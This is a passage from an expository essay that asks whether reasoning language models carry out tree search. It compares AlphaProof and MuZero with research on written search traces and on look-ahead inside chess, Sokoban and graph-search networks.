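where *n* is the number of times it has sampled tactics at the node and N is the number of visits. A second batch arrives after about 2,150 visits, a third after 6,800 and a fourth after 13,400. Even a search of 16,000 simulations, the maximum in training, would consider at most 24 tactics at the root. AlphaProof's trees are narrow for a problem with infinitely many moves, and they rely heavily on the policy to suggest something useful.

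AlphaProof runs a single search for each proof attempt and never commits to a first tactic, whereas MuZero searches, plays a move, and searches again from the new position. AlphaProof can do this because it has no opponent and can safely return to any earlier state in Lean. The search ends when it finds a complete proof or disproof, or when the search budget runs out.

The fifth mark of tree search therefore applies differently to AlphaProof than to MuZero. AlphaProof uses the values from deeper in the tree to decide where to search next, whereas MuZero uses them to choose a move. In AlphaProof, these values thus determine which proof the search finds, if any. Only Lean's check determines whether the result counts as a proof, so overrating a branch can waste time but can't lead to a wrong answer.

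### Training on translated problems

The developers first trained the network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on 300,000 pairs of states and tactics from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library. After that, the network learned from its own searches.

AlphaProof needs new theorems to train on, whereas a game program can always start from the same opening position. People have written relatively few theorems in Lean, so the team fine-tuned a version of Gemini, Google's language model, to translate problems from ordinary language. It translated about 1 million problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Many of the translations were wrong. Experts judged 60% of the final system's translations correct on 50 representative Olympiad problems. A mistranslated statement is still usable for training, even if it is false, because AlphaProof chooses at random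 whether to try to prove or disprove each statement.

During training, a scheduling program favored problems that AlphaProof had solved on some recent attempts but not others. It started a typical problem at 250 simulations and raised the budget by 17% for every recent failure. The network trained only on the proofs and disproofs that the search found, learning to predict each tactic and the number of steps that remained.

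Like DeepSeek-R1, AlphaProof needs successful attempts to learn from, whereas MuZero learns from every search. But R1's training reinforces the whole trace, while AlphaProof extracts the finished proof from the search tree and learns only from that. Its network therefore learns to write the steps of a proof but is not trained on the branches that the search abandoned.

This phase took about 80,000 TPU-days (one TPU-day is a day on one of Google's chips for neural networks). The translations took another 100,000. By the end, AlphaProof solved about 30% of historical Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations. Earlier versions of the network could not match that even with far larger searches. The policy and value estimates now contained much of what the program had once needed search to find, as they did in MuZero's Atari agents.

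### Training again on a single problem

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof adds test-time reinforcement learning. Gemini writes variants of the problem in Lean, including special cases, generalizations, possible lemmas and analogous statements. It then builds on the most promising variants over further rounds, until there are several hundred thousand. AlphaProof repeats its training procedure on these variants and the original problem, which produces a network specialized for that problem.

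This process goes beyond ordinary search, which grows a tree but leaves the network's weights fixed. Because the weights change here, the specialist may propose tactics for the original problem that the general network would almost never have sampled. A reasoning model can try an easier version of a problem in its chain of thought, but what it finds stays in the text and does not change the network.

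Hubert and colleagues tested both methods on 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students, and on 189 from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. They left geometry out of the Olympiad set because Lean's library was inadequate for it.

| Average compute per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
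| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time training, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time training, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The AlphaProof paper concludes that test-time training goes well beyond what search can do alone. But test-time training also used far more compute, with budgets 100 and 1,000 times the largest search budget. Between two minutes and twelve hours of TPU time, search gained roughly four points for every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, 500 TPU-days of search would have reached about 56% and 53% on the two benchmarks, not far below the results of test-time training. This probably overestimates search, because its gains tend to flatten. Still, these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from changing the weights and how much from the additional compute.

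The gains also varied by subject. With the largest budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the Olympiad problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics.

### The 2024 Olympiad

DeepMind tried an earlier version of the system on the problems of the 2024 IMO as soon as the organizers released them. AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, two in algebra and one in number theory. These included the hardest problem of the contest, which only five human contestants solved. It failed on both combinatorics problems. Another program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, which brought the total to 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers graded the proofs and gave each full marks.

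AlphaProof needed two to three days of test-time training for each of its three solutions. Human contestants work in two sessions of four and a half hours each, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

Experts translated the five problems into Lean by hand for AlphaProof. In a side experiment, the automatic translator succeeded only on the three problems that AlphaProof solved. Some problems require an answer as well as a proof, for example "find all functions such that…". For these, Gemini generated 500 candidate answers per problem, and AlphaProof tried for up to ten minutes to refute each one. It eliminated 99% of the wrong candidates for the first problem and 98% for the second, but only 7% for the sixth, the hardest one.

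The medal came from combining tree search with a language model's guesses, human translation and days of further training, so it is weak evidence of how far the search would have got alone.

### What a reasoning model would have to supply itself

AlphaProof divides the work of finding a proof among a network, a search program and a proof checker. A reasoning model that searched within a single chain of thought would have to do nearly all of that work with one network.

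Some theorem provers write out a whole proof and use Lean only to check it at the end. Kripner and Straka explain that such a prover must itself predict how each step changes the proof state, since it needs the state to choose a valid next step. It therefore has to act as both the policy and the transition model. They consider this harder, though some provers that work this way and keep no explicit tree have since become extremely strong. A model that reasons in ordinary language must also fill both roles, with the added difficulty that no kernel checks the result. Google DeepMind warn that such systems can produce intermediate steps that are plausible but wrong.

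The table's last column shows where a reasoning model working without external tools would have to get each part of the search.

| | MuZero | AlphaProof | Reasoning model, if it searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition model | A trained network (*g*) | Lean | The language model, in its text or its activations |
| Values | A trained network (*f*) | The proof network, which estimates the tactics remaining | The same language model, as written verdicts or in its activations |
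| Memory of the tree | The search program | The search program, with saved Lean states | The text so far, which the model reads through attention, or the activations |
| Selection rule | A formula in the code, then a choice by visit counts | A formula in the code, until a proof or disproof turns up | Whatever habits the network acquired in training |
| Check on the result | None before the move; the game shows who wins | Lean's kernel | The model's own review; a separate checker scores answers only in training |

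## The first view: the chain of thought is a search written out in words

On the first view, a reasoning model has no separate search program, so it searches by writing. Its chain of thought lists the nodes of a tree in the order the model visits them, and the text also serves as the model's memory of the tree.

### Making 24 in one trace

Take again the puzzle of making 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13, using each number once. In written search, the trace might run like this:

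| Sentence in the trace | Role | Numbers left |
|---|---|---|
| "Try 13 + 9 = 22." | Propose | 4, 10, 22 |
| "22 + 4 = 26, and 26 − 10 = 16, no." | Propose twice, evaluate | 16 |
| "Or 10 − 4 = 6, and 22 + 6 = 28, no." | Backtrack to 4, 10, 22; propose twice, evaluate | 28 |
| "I don't think 22 works." | Evaluate | 4, 10, 22 |
| "Back to the original numbers." | Backtrack to the root | 4, 9, 10, 13 |
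| "13 − 9 = 4." | Propose | 4, 4, 10 |
| "10 − 4 = 6 again, and 4 × 6 = 24." | Propose twice | 24 |
| "So the answer is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4)." | Stop | |

The same search drawn as a tree:

```
4, 9, 10, 13
├── 13 + 9 = 22, leaving 4, 10, 22
│   ├── 22 + 4 = 26, leaving 10, 26
│   │   └── 26 − 10 = 16   (fails)
│   └── 10 − 4 = 6, leaving 6, 22
│       └── 22 + 6 = 28    (fails)
└── 13 − 9 = 4, leaving 4, 4, 10
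    └── 10 − 4 = 6, leaving 4, 6
        └── 4 × 6 = 24     (solved)
```

This is a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying the next. The trace's conclusion that 22 doesn't work is correct but unproven. Each move combines a pair of numbers with one of four operations, so there are 24 possible first moves, then 12, then 4. That gives 1,152 paths, which matches the count in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) for a puzzle of this size. After 13 + 9 there are 48 ways to continue, and all of them miss 24. An exhaustive program would check all 48, but the trace checks only two, so "I don't think 22 works" is a value estimate.

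The trace seems to have all five marks of tree search. It contains two first moves, the numbers each would leave, judgments of those numbers, and a return to the root. The fifth mark holds in the same way as in AlphaProof, because if 22 + 6 had made 24, the trace would have stopped there with a different answer.

This view is strongest for puzzles whose solutions are easy to recognize. But in a game, a model can write out several lines of play and then choose its move for other reasons, as Chen and colleagues found in four-in-a-row.

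Written search may even have an advantage over external search, because the model can reuse work from earlier branches. In the example, the second branch reuses 10 − 4 = 6, which the model computed on the first. Kang, Teh and Lee (2026) point out in *LinTree* that a model writing its own search can see the whole history at every step, while the usual external programs show it only the current path. In MuZero, too, what the search finds on one branch affects the others mainly through values and visit counts.

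### Networks trained on search histories

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, tested whether a network can carry out a written search like the one in the example. They trained a network from scratch on the written records of search programs playing Countdown, a version of the 24 game in which the target varies. Each problem had four input numbers and a target from 10 to 100. Twelve search strategies, some depth-first and some breadth-first, produced 500,000 search histories, including all their dead ends. Only 57% of these histories reached the target.

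*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a short example of the format, in which the goal is to make 10 from 2, 3 and 5. The history starts with 2 × 5 = 10, labels the resulting state (3 and 10) as a new node, and moves there. Both 3 + 10 and 10 − 3 miss the target, so the history names the root node and moves back to it. The next attempt, 2 × 3, also fails, and the one after that reaches the target with 2 + 3 = 5 and 5 + 5 = 10.

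The network had 250 million parameters and solved 51.3% of new puzzles. A second network of the same kind, trained on 500,000 correct solutions with the searching removed, solved only 25.7%, although its training data contained far more correct answers. The search programs did slightly better than the first network on average, but they did arithmetic exactly, while the network had to predict the result of every move and made about two arithmetic errors per history.

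It did not simply copy one program either. The states it visited overlapped most with those of a depth-first strategy, but the overlap was only 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised accuracy by five or six percentage points. The improved networks also solved about 4% of a set of puzzles that none of the twelve strategies had solved.

Gandhi and colleagues wrote the states, the returns and the goal checks into these histories but left out the search programs' value estimates, or heuristics, because they wanted the network to form its own. So even here the text contained only part of the search, and any evaluation of unfinished states had to happen in the activations.

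In *Beyond A∗*, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) put the evaluations in the text as well. They recorded runs of A∗, a standard search algorithm that always expands the state with the lowest sum of the path length so far and the estimated length remaining. Each line of a recorded run adds a state to the tree or marks one as finished, and gives both lengths.

The networks trained on these histories wrote out thousands of tokens without a mistake on more than 90% of test mazes. With limited training data, even the smallest of them beat a much larger network trained only on solutions. The team did not see the accumulation of errors that usually limits learned models. They credit attention, which lets each new line draw on all the earlier ones, whereas MuZero's dynamics function has only the previous hidden state to work from.

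They then had a network generate many histories for each training task and trained it on those that were shorter than the original and still ended in an optimal plan. The resulting model, Searchformer, found optimal solutions to 93.7% of unseen Sokoban puzzles, with up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the A∗ program it had learned from.

But a written search uses most of its tokens on dead ends, and a model could use them for fresh attempts instead. Qin and colleagues compared the two approaches with equal compute. They trained one model on records of depth-first searches, and it searched in a single long output. They trained the other on solutions alone, and it produced many short answers and passed if any was right.

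The solution-only network did better on Countdown, but the searching network did better on hard Sudoku puzzles, with only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in. The team attributes the Sudoku result to the deeper search tree. *Stream of Search* had found that searching worked better on Countdown, but it did not give the solution-only network extra attempts to make up for its shorter outputs. Making many attempts also requires an outside checker to pick out the correct one, and a checker isn't always available.

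The searching network did worse than its rival on Countdown partly because it had learned the inefficiencies of the depth-first program that produced its training data. It tended to make many mistakes on the same puzzles as that program. When the team removed one intermediate step from the training histories, so that the network had to look one step ahead internally, it did about as well as its rival. Reinforcement learning also helped the original searching network, which then solved nearly 70% of the test puzzles, compared with 57% for the depth-first program. The set of puzzles it solved also became less similar to the program's.

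### How a model comes to backtrack

These networks learned to search from histories that researchers had prepared. Reinforcement learning on final answers provides no such histories, so anyone who holds the first view has to explain where a reasoning model's search comes from.

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compares two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, after the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. Both performed poorly at first. Qwen improved sharply after about 30 training steps, as its responses grew longer, and reached about 60% accuracy. Llama ended at about 30%.

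The team used another language model to count four behaviors in the traces:

- backtracking, or dropping an approach that has failed
- verification, or checking a result
- setting subgoals
- backward chaining, or working back from the target

Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning, and its gains coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking.

To test whether the behaviors caused the gains, the team first trained Llama on a small set of worked Countdown examples that contained them, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now matched Qwen. It did just as well when every example ended in a wrong answer, so the benefit can't have come from seeing correct solutions. In two control conditions, where the examples contained either an empty chain of thought or a long one filled with placeholder tokens, Llama stayed at around 30 to 35%. In a further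 experiment, continued training on mathematical web pages selected for the same behaviors also brought Llama up to Qwen's rate of improvement.

On this explanation, some models pick up a habit of backtracking from the text they learn to predict, and reinforcement learning strengthens it where it helps. When the examples contained all four behaviors, training amplified backtracking and verification and suppressed the other two. The placeholder result particularly supports the first view, because the placeholder tokens gave the model just as much room for computation as words did but didn't help.

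The evidence comes from small models on one puzzle that nearly requires trial and error, so it may not carry over to subjects where a good first idea matters more. The evidence is also less clear late in training, when Qwen stopped writing verdicts, such as that 8 × 35 is too high, and just listed attempts until one worked. Either the model had begun evaluating attempts in its activations, or it was evaluating them less.

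### Measuring the tree in real traces

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReJump*, looked for trees in the traces of full-sized reasoning models. They represent each trace as a tree whose nodes are partial solutions, together with the order in which the trace visits those nodes. They label each move as a calculation, a verification or a backtrack, and call a move between nodes that aren't neighbors a "jump".

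Their main measure is the jump distance, the average number of branches between one attempted solution and the next. In the tree for 4, 9, 10 and 13, going from the first failure (16) to the second (28) crosses four branches, two up and two down. Going from there to the solution crosses six, through the root, so the average is five. A short distance means the model varies its last few steps, and a long one means it starts over.

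Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, extracted the trees. On 82 test traces with known trees, its extractions scored 0.94 out of 1 for similarity to those trees, but Gemini had also drafted the wording of the traces. On real traces about mathematics problems, human checkers judged roughly 80% of the extractions correct.

Reasoning models differ in how much they search on the same puzzle. Asked to make 24 from 3, 11, 11 and 12, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 Mini Beta went directly to (3 − 11/11) × 12, while DeepSeek-R1 reached it after failed attempts that made 31 and 26. Across all the puzzles, R1 and Grok were about equally accurate, but R1 tried more solutions and jumped further between them, while a larger share of Grok's attempts succeeded. R1's sprawling traces therefore don't represent all reasoning models.

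Zeng and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary models from the same developers prompted to think step by step. A single attempt at the 24 game was about equally likely to succeed in both groups. The reasoning models solved more puzzles because they made more attempts, and more varied ones.

We would expect that pattern from a model that has learned to search, but also from one that has learned to keep guessing. Only the first uses earlier attempts to guide later ones, and counting attempts can't show whether a model does this. Variety seems to matter. When the team generated three traces per puzzle and took the answer from the one with the longest jumps, QwQ-32B solved 82% of the puzzles, compared with 76% for a majority vote among the three.

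Training also adapts the jumps to the task. During reinforcement learning on the 24 game, a small model's jumps grew longer. On a set of school mathematics problems, which usually have only one or two good routes, another model's jumps grew shorter while its success rate per attempt rose. A policy that branches when branching helps would behave like this, which counts against the idea that the second thoughts in a trace are only a verbal habit.

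### A tree without labels

A search program stores a pointer from every node to its parent. An ordinary trace has none, and a phrase like "let me try a different approach" doesn't specify which state the model is returning to, so the model has to infer it from the text. Researchers who write their own training traces can avoid this problem. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), a special marker signals each return, followed by the full list of restored numbers.

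To measure how much this matters, Kang and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on search histories from three domains: rearranging stacks of blocks, crossing a grid with obstacles, and a simplified Sokoban. In one version of the histories, each line gave only the action and the resulting state. In the other, each state had a number, and each line began with the number of the state it continued from. The models trained on each version then went through reinforcement learning with a reward for correct plans and a small penalty for long searches.

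For comparison, the team trained the same model as a heuristic for an external best-first search, a program that always expands the option with the best score. In that role the model received only one state at a time. The table shows the share of problems solved, with the average number of expansions (steps of search) in brackets.

| After reinforcement learning | Blocks | Grid | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
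| Written search, no pointers | 97.3% (8.3) | 94.9% (14.8) | 85.9% (63.5) |
| Written search, with pointers | 100% (7.3) | 100% (14.3) | 89.6% (52.8) |
| External search | 99.8% (8.6) | 100% (17.0) | 99.1% (64.1) |

Without pointers, the written search solved fewer problems than the external one in all three domains, even though it could use the whole search history. With pointers, it caught up in two domains and needed fewer expansions in all three. It still solved fewer problems in Sokoban, probably because it had to predict the positions of the player and boxes after each move, while the external program had exact transitions. When the team blocked invalid moves, the written search's solve rate reached 98.9%.

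Many of the failures happened after the model had already found a solution. In 71% of the Sokoban problems that the version without pointers got wrong, its history contained a path to the goal, but the model then wrote down a different, incorrect plan. For the version with pointers, the figure was 45%.

Later steps may also depend on earlier ones. On the grid, the written searches visited states that were slightly further apart (4.19 steps on average with pointers and 4.11 without) than those visited by the external search (3.99). Kang and colleagues suggest that a model with the search history in its context tends to avoid areas it has already covered. The differences are small, and the results come from one very small model in three artificial domains.

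The result partly supports the first view, because the model clearly used the tree structure when the text supplied it. But the traces of most reasoning models don't supply it, so those models probably remember the tree less well than we would expect from a context window that holds everything.

### Wandering and giving up early

Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, argue that reasoning models do not search systematically. They define a systematic exploration as one that makes only valid moves, reaches a goal, and contains no unnecessary states. A state is necessary if removing it would break the chain of moves or lose a goal or a dead end.

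They found violations of every kind. In the 24 game with 2, 8, 12 and 13, one trace tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 again and again, once with the terms in a different order, before finding 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). Another alternated between two failed ideas about 90 times until it ran out of tokens. Some traces used the same number twice. When the researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to summarize its attempts, the summary included only a few of them.

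Lu and colleagues also explain why such lapses could go unnoticed on easy problems. Suppose a solver has to make *d* two-way decisions, *m* of the possible endings are solutions, and at each decision it keeps the branch it needs with probability *q*. Its chance of finding a solution is then

P = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

With q = 0.95 and ten solutions, the solver almost always succeeds at depth 5 and succeeds 99% of the time at depth 20, but only 57% of the time at depth 50. With a single solution, the success rates at those depths are 81%, 38% and 8%. The formula assumes that the solver misses each solution independently. But the solver would lose solutions on the same branch together, so with several solutions, its success rate could start to fall at a shallower depth than the formula predicts.

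In one test, six models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, had to list all the distinct orderings of a set with repeated elements. As the number of orderings grew, the share that the models listed fell, sooner for the smaller models but eventually for all six.

This is limited evidence against the first view, because MuZero and AlphaProof would fail the same definition. MuZero's 800 simulations cover a tiny part of the possible continuations in Go, and AlphaProof considers at most 24 tactics at the root. Good search programs deliberately leave most of the tree unexplored. Listing every ordering requires completeness, which neither program attempts. The models tested also date from early 2025 or before, and having to write their thoughts in a prescribed format may have hindered them.

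The repetitions are harder to reconcile with search. MuZero also passes through the same node many times, but each pass adds something new below it, whereas redoing the same sum adds nothing. Zeng and colleagues found that all five models they studied sometimes re-entered a path they had already finished, and that the reasoning models did so more often than the ordinary ones. Longer traces give more opportunity for this, but it still weakens the case for the fourth mark, the return to earlier nodes, because a search that doesn't keep track of which branches are closed can't return reliably to the open ones.

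A related complaint is "underthinking", which Zeng and colleagues describe as abandoning promising lines too early. Lu and colleagues saw models drop a good approach halfway and start on something unrelated, but did not count the cases because the behavior is hard to define. A defender of the first view can reply that a searcher with poor value estimates would do the same. The example trace gave up on 22 after two tries out of 48 and happened to be right. If it had started with 13 − 9 and given up as quickly, it would have thrown away the solution while still searching a tree. For the 24 game, at least, the complaint is testable, because a short program can check whether 24 was still reachable from any state a model abandoned.

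## The second view: the search runs inside the network

On the second view, a network can work through alternatives in its activations and write down only some of them, or only the result. A trace that drops a branch after two attempts may look careless only because it leaves out other attempts the model made. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 Mini Beta went directly to a solution of the 24 game, they may have searched before writing the first number, or they may have guessed well. The text alone isn't enough to tell which.

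The clearest evidence that networks can search in this way comes from game-playing networks that run without a search program. Researchers know the rules of these games and can compute the best moves, so they know what to look for in the activations.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that works much like AlphaZero, with a search program that calls a neural network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network's policy without the search program. The policy takes a position and gives every legal move a probability in a single pass through 15 layers. It still reached a rating above 2,600 on the chess website Lichess.

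The network is a transformer, like a language model, but its tokens are the 64 squares of the board, so researchers can examine what it stores about each square. The team collected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version does not. In their main example, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The team counts each player's turn as one move, so the checkmate is the third move. If the network chooses the sacrifice because of the checkmate, it should represent something about h4 before any piece has moved.

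The researchers tested this with activation patching. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered board, for example with one piece removed. They then copied the activations for a single square from the second run into the first and measured how far the probability of the right move fell. A large fall means the activations for that square held information the network needed. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands had an average effect equivalent to lowering the probability from 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's square, the one with the largest effect in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

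One attention head, a component that copies information between tokens, appears to carry this information back from the third move's square to the first move's square. The head computes a weight for each of 4,096 pairs of squares. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting only the weight for the third and first moves' squares to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. Removing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

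Other heads follow the legal moves of one type of piece. In puzzles with longer solutions, the team took the heads for the piece that makes the third move and blocked the information they carried away from its landing square. The effect was again at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%, this time in 60% of the puzzles. This suggests that the network computes some consequences of the third move as well as the move itself. A probe also predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

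These results all concern look-ahead along one line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines, which is what they would call search. Cruz (2025) tried to test this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles in which two lines were about equally good and the network gave each a probability of roughly 50%. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other line. A later move therefore affected the choice between two first moves, as the fifth mark of tree search requires.

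Cruz also found signs of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was only faintly detectable. The same head was involved, and it responded to certain patterns of landing squares wherever they occurred in the sequence, which is evidence for a general procedure. But the head largely ignored other patterns and mattered most when checkmate was near, which might mean that the network has learned a stock of tactical patterns. Cruz could not determine whether the network plans or does sophisticated pattern matching.

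This version of Leela learned to imitate the results of Monte Carlo tree searches guided by an earlier network. Its look-ahead may be a compressed form of those searches, much as MuZero's policy absorbed the results of its own searches. Reinforcement learning on final answers doesn't give reasoning models search results to imitate.

### When the network finds the move and plays another

Look-ahead inside a network does not always determine what the network does. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out, at each layer, the move that Leela's network would choose if its computation stopped there. They found 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the solution but the final output was a different move. About 46% of these puzzles end in checkmate.

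The team repeated the look-ahead tests on these puzzles and found the same pattern as in the solved ones, with somewhat smaller effects. Their probe located the third move with up to 79% accuracy, versus 90% on the solved puzzles. The change came in the last layers, which increasingly favored safe moves over sacrifices. When the team shifted the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

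The network outputs a value as well as a policy. In 97% of the puzzles, it gave the position after the right move a higher chance of winning than the position after the move it had chosen. Even a one-move external search using these values would therefore have preferred the right move in those puzzles.

The training target was not the cause either. The team ran the search that normally produces the targets, and it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the right move. Playing safe probably helps in most games, but the network also did it in these puzzles, where it did harm. The fifth mark fails here because the network represents the winning line but other tendencies determine its move. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence that a model chose its answer by searching.

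### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a type of network that learns the game from rewards alone, with no search program and no separate transition model. The network is recurrent, meaning it keeps a hidden state and feeds it back into its layers. The usual version runs through its three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick. It plays Sokoban better than MuZero, according to Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*.

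Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The probes did far better with the network's activations than with only the board. Together, their predictions trace routes from boxes to targets.

These routes change as the agent computes. In some levels it first planned a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the team made the agent wait five steps before moving, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the probe readings predicted its actions more accurately. During training, the agent began to benefit from extra time around when the probes began to work well.

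To test whether the plans cause the moves, the team built levels with a short and a long route and altered the activations to favor the long one. The agent took the long route in 90 to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they altered. When the two routes were for a box, the alteration worked in 56 to 81% of cases. Random alterations of similar size worked in at most about a third of cases.

### How the Sokoban plans grow

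Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the algorithm from the weights of another DRC agent. Its hidden state consists of 96 channels, each of which is a grid of numbers laid over the board. The team calls 59 of them path channels. Most of these stand for a single direction, and a high number on a square means that the agent or a box will move that way from there. The algorithm has four parts:

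1. **Starting.** The network activates path channels near the agent, the boxes and the targets.
2. **Extending.** Learned weights extend each path to neighboring squares, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They favor straight lines, and weaker weights add turns.
3. **Pruning.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which stop a path from growing. The same weights also carry these negative numbers back along the path, which erases its last few steps and lets another route emerge.
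4. **Choosing.** If two routes would send a box in different directions from the same square, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger is left.

In one level, a box could go down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes were active at first, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within two moves. When the researchers cut the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

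They also altered activations to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take:

| What the team altered | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that hold the next move | about 99% |
| Path channels for boxes | 86.3% |
| Path channels for the agent | 53.2% |
| Box plans, using a probe | 82.5% |
| Agent plans, using a probe | 20.7% |

The channels for the agent's own path scored lower because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box. Probes did worse than the channels because, according to Taufeeque and colleagues, a probe also picks up activity that merely correlates with the plan.

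In a separate test, they erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered the share by 10.5%. The agent had trained only on 10×10 boards, but it solved a 40×40 level after the team made the weights that extend paths 1.4 times as strong. That would be hard to explain if the agent had only memorised situations.

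This algorithm comes closer to the five marks than the look-ahead in Leela. It represents competing routes, and its weights encode how a push changes a box's position, which is part of a transition model. The strength of a path works somewhat like a value estimate, although it doesn't measure the path's length. The agent tends to choose shorter routes because they connect first. Pruning lets the algorithm abandon a route, and an obstacle several squares away can change the first push.

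The agent's network draws all its routes on one map instead of building a tree with a separate node for every arrangement of the boxes. It uses separate channels for later moves when two boxes will cross the same square at different times. The method depends on the grid, since the same small set of weights can extend a path from any square. A proof has no such layout, so a language model would need a different mechanism to search for one.

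### Reasoning in vectors

Developers can also modify a language model so that it reasons without writing. An ordinary model converts its last hidden state, a long list of numbers, into a token, which loses most of the information. Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), a method that Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, skips this conversion for part of the reasoning and feeds the hidden state straight back in as the next input. During training, these hidden states gradually replace the written reasoning steps.

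A written step usually commits the model to one branch, but a vector can mix several. Zhu and colleagues used this in a 2025 proof about graphs, which are sets of points joined by arrows. The task is to determine whether you can get from one point to another by following the arrows.

Suppose that A leads to B and C, and that B leads to D. Each point has its own vector, and the search starts with the vector for A. At each step, the model adds the vectors of all points one arrow further on. Leaving out the weights, this gives:

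- at the start: A
- after one step: A + B + C
- after two steps: A + B + C + D

After two steps, the vector contains every point within two arrows of A. This is a breadth-first search, with all its branches held in superposition in one vector. To answer, the model checks whether the vector contains the goal. Zhu and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can solve the problem this way in at most as many steps as the graph's diameter (the length of the longest of the shortest routes between its points). A depth-first search written in words would have to visit the branches one at a time.

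The proof covers a task that needs very little evaluation, because a point is either the goal or not. In chess or Go, the model would also have to keep a value for each state in the mixture and pass those values back to the first move. A fixed-length vector can keep only a limited number of states distinct at once.

The model that Cui and Ye studied also reasons in vectors. It passes its hidden state through the same four layers repeatedly, 30 times in their study. Because it was trained with varying numbers of passes, its output layers can produce an answer after any pass. Cui and Ye tested it on 260 four-option questions, presenting each in 25 different orders, and it switched away from its initial top answer in 32% of cases. For example, when asked how to classify a starfish, its top answer was first "fish" and then "echinoderm".

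The model was 34% more accurate on instances with such a switch than on the others. This is only a correlation, since the questions that prompt a switch may differ from the rest. The model ended on the correct answer in 52% of switches. In 72%, it abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. Cui and Ye compare that with a chance level of 25%, but their figures for the three wrong options add up to 100%, so the model apparently never abandoned a correct answer. A fairer chance level is therefore one in three, which is still well below 72%.

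They also replaced the wrong options with implausible ones. In the abstract, they report that this made exploration 54% shorter, but in the body of the paper, they report that the plausible options took 54% more steps, which would make the reduction about 35%. When none of the options was correct, the probability stayed spread out through all 30 passes.

This is not tree search. The model has no consequences to predict. Its probabilities are a kind of evaluation, but when the most probable option changes, the model isn't returning to an earlier node, because it doesn't resume work from a state it had left. There are also no deeper nodes, so the fifth mark can't apply. The same curves could come from a process that gathers evidence for all four options at once, with similarity of meaning taking effect early and factual knowledge later.

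### How much search fits into one pass

An ordinary model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how deeply it can search. That limit varies with the problem, and in theory it is surprisingly high for graphs.

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Kim and He (2024) trained small transformers on graphs. Given a starting point and a goal, the network had to name the next point on a path to the goal without writing any intermediate steps. They balanced the training examples so that shortcuts would not work, and a six-layer network then learned the task almost perfectly on graphs of up to 41 points.

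Tracing how information moved between the network's layers showed that it searches from every point at once. For each point, the network stores a set of other points that can be reached by following the arrows, and each layer merges these sets. If point 3 is two steps from point 1, and point 5 is two steps from point 3, merging their sets shows that point 5 is four steps from point 1. The range of the search can therefore double with every layer. This fits theoretical results, summarized in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), that a logarithmic number of layers is both necessary and sufficient for this kind of problem.

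Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, give an exact figure for one construction. With *k* layers, where *k* is at least 3, a transformer can check before each move whether a branch leads to the goal within

L = 1 + 2^(k−3)

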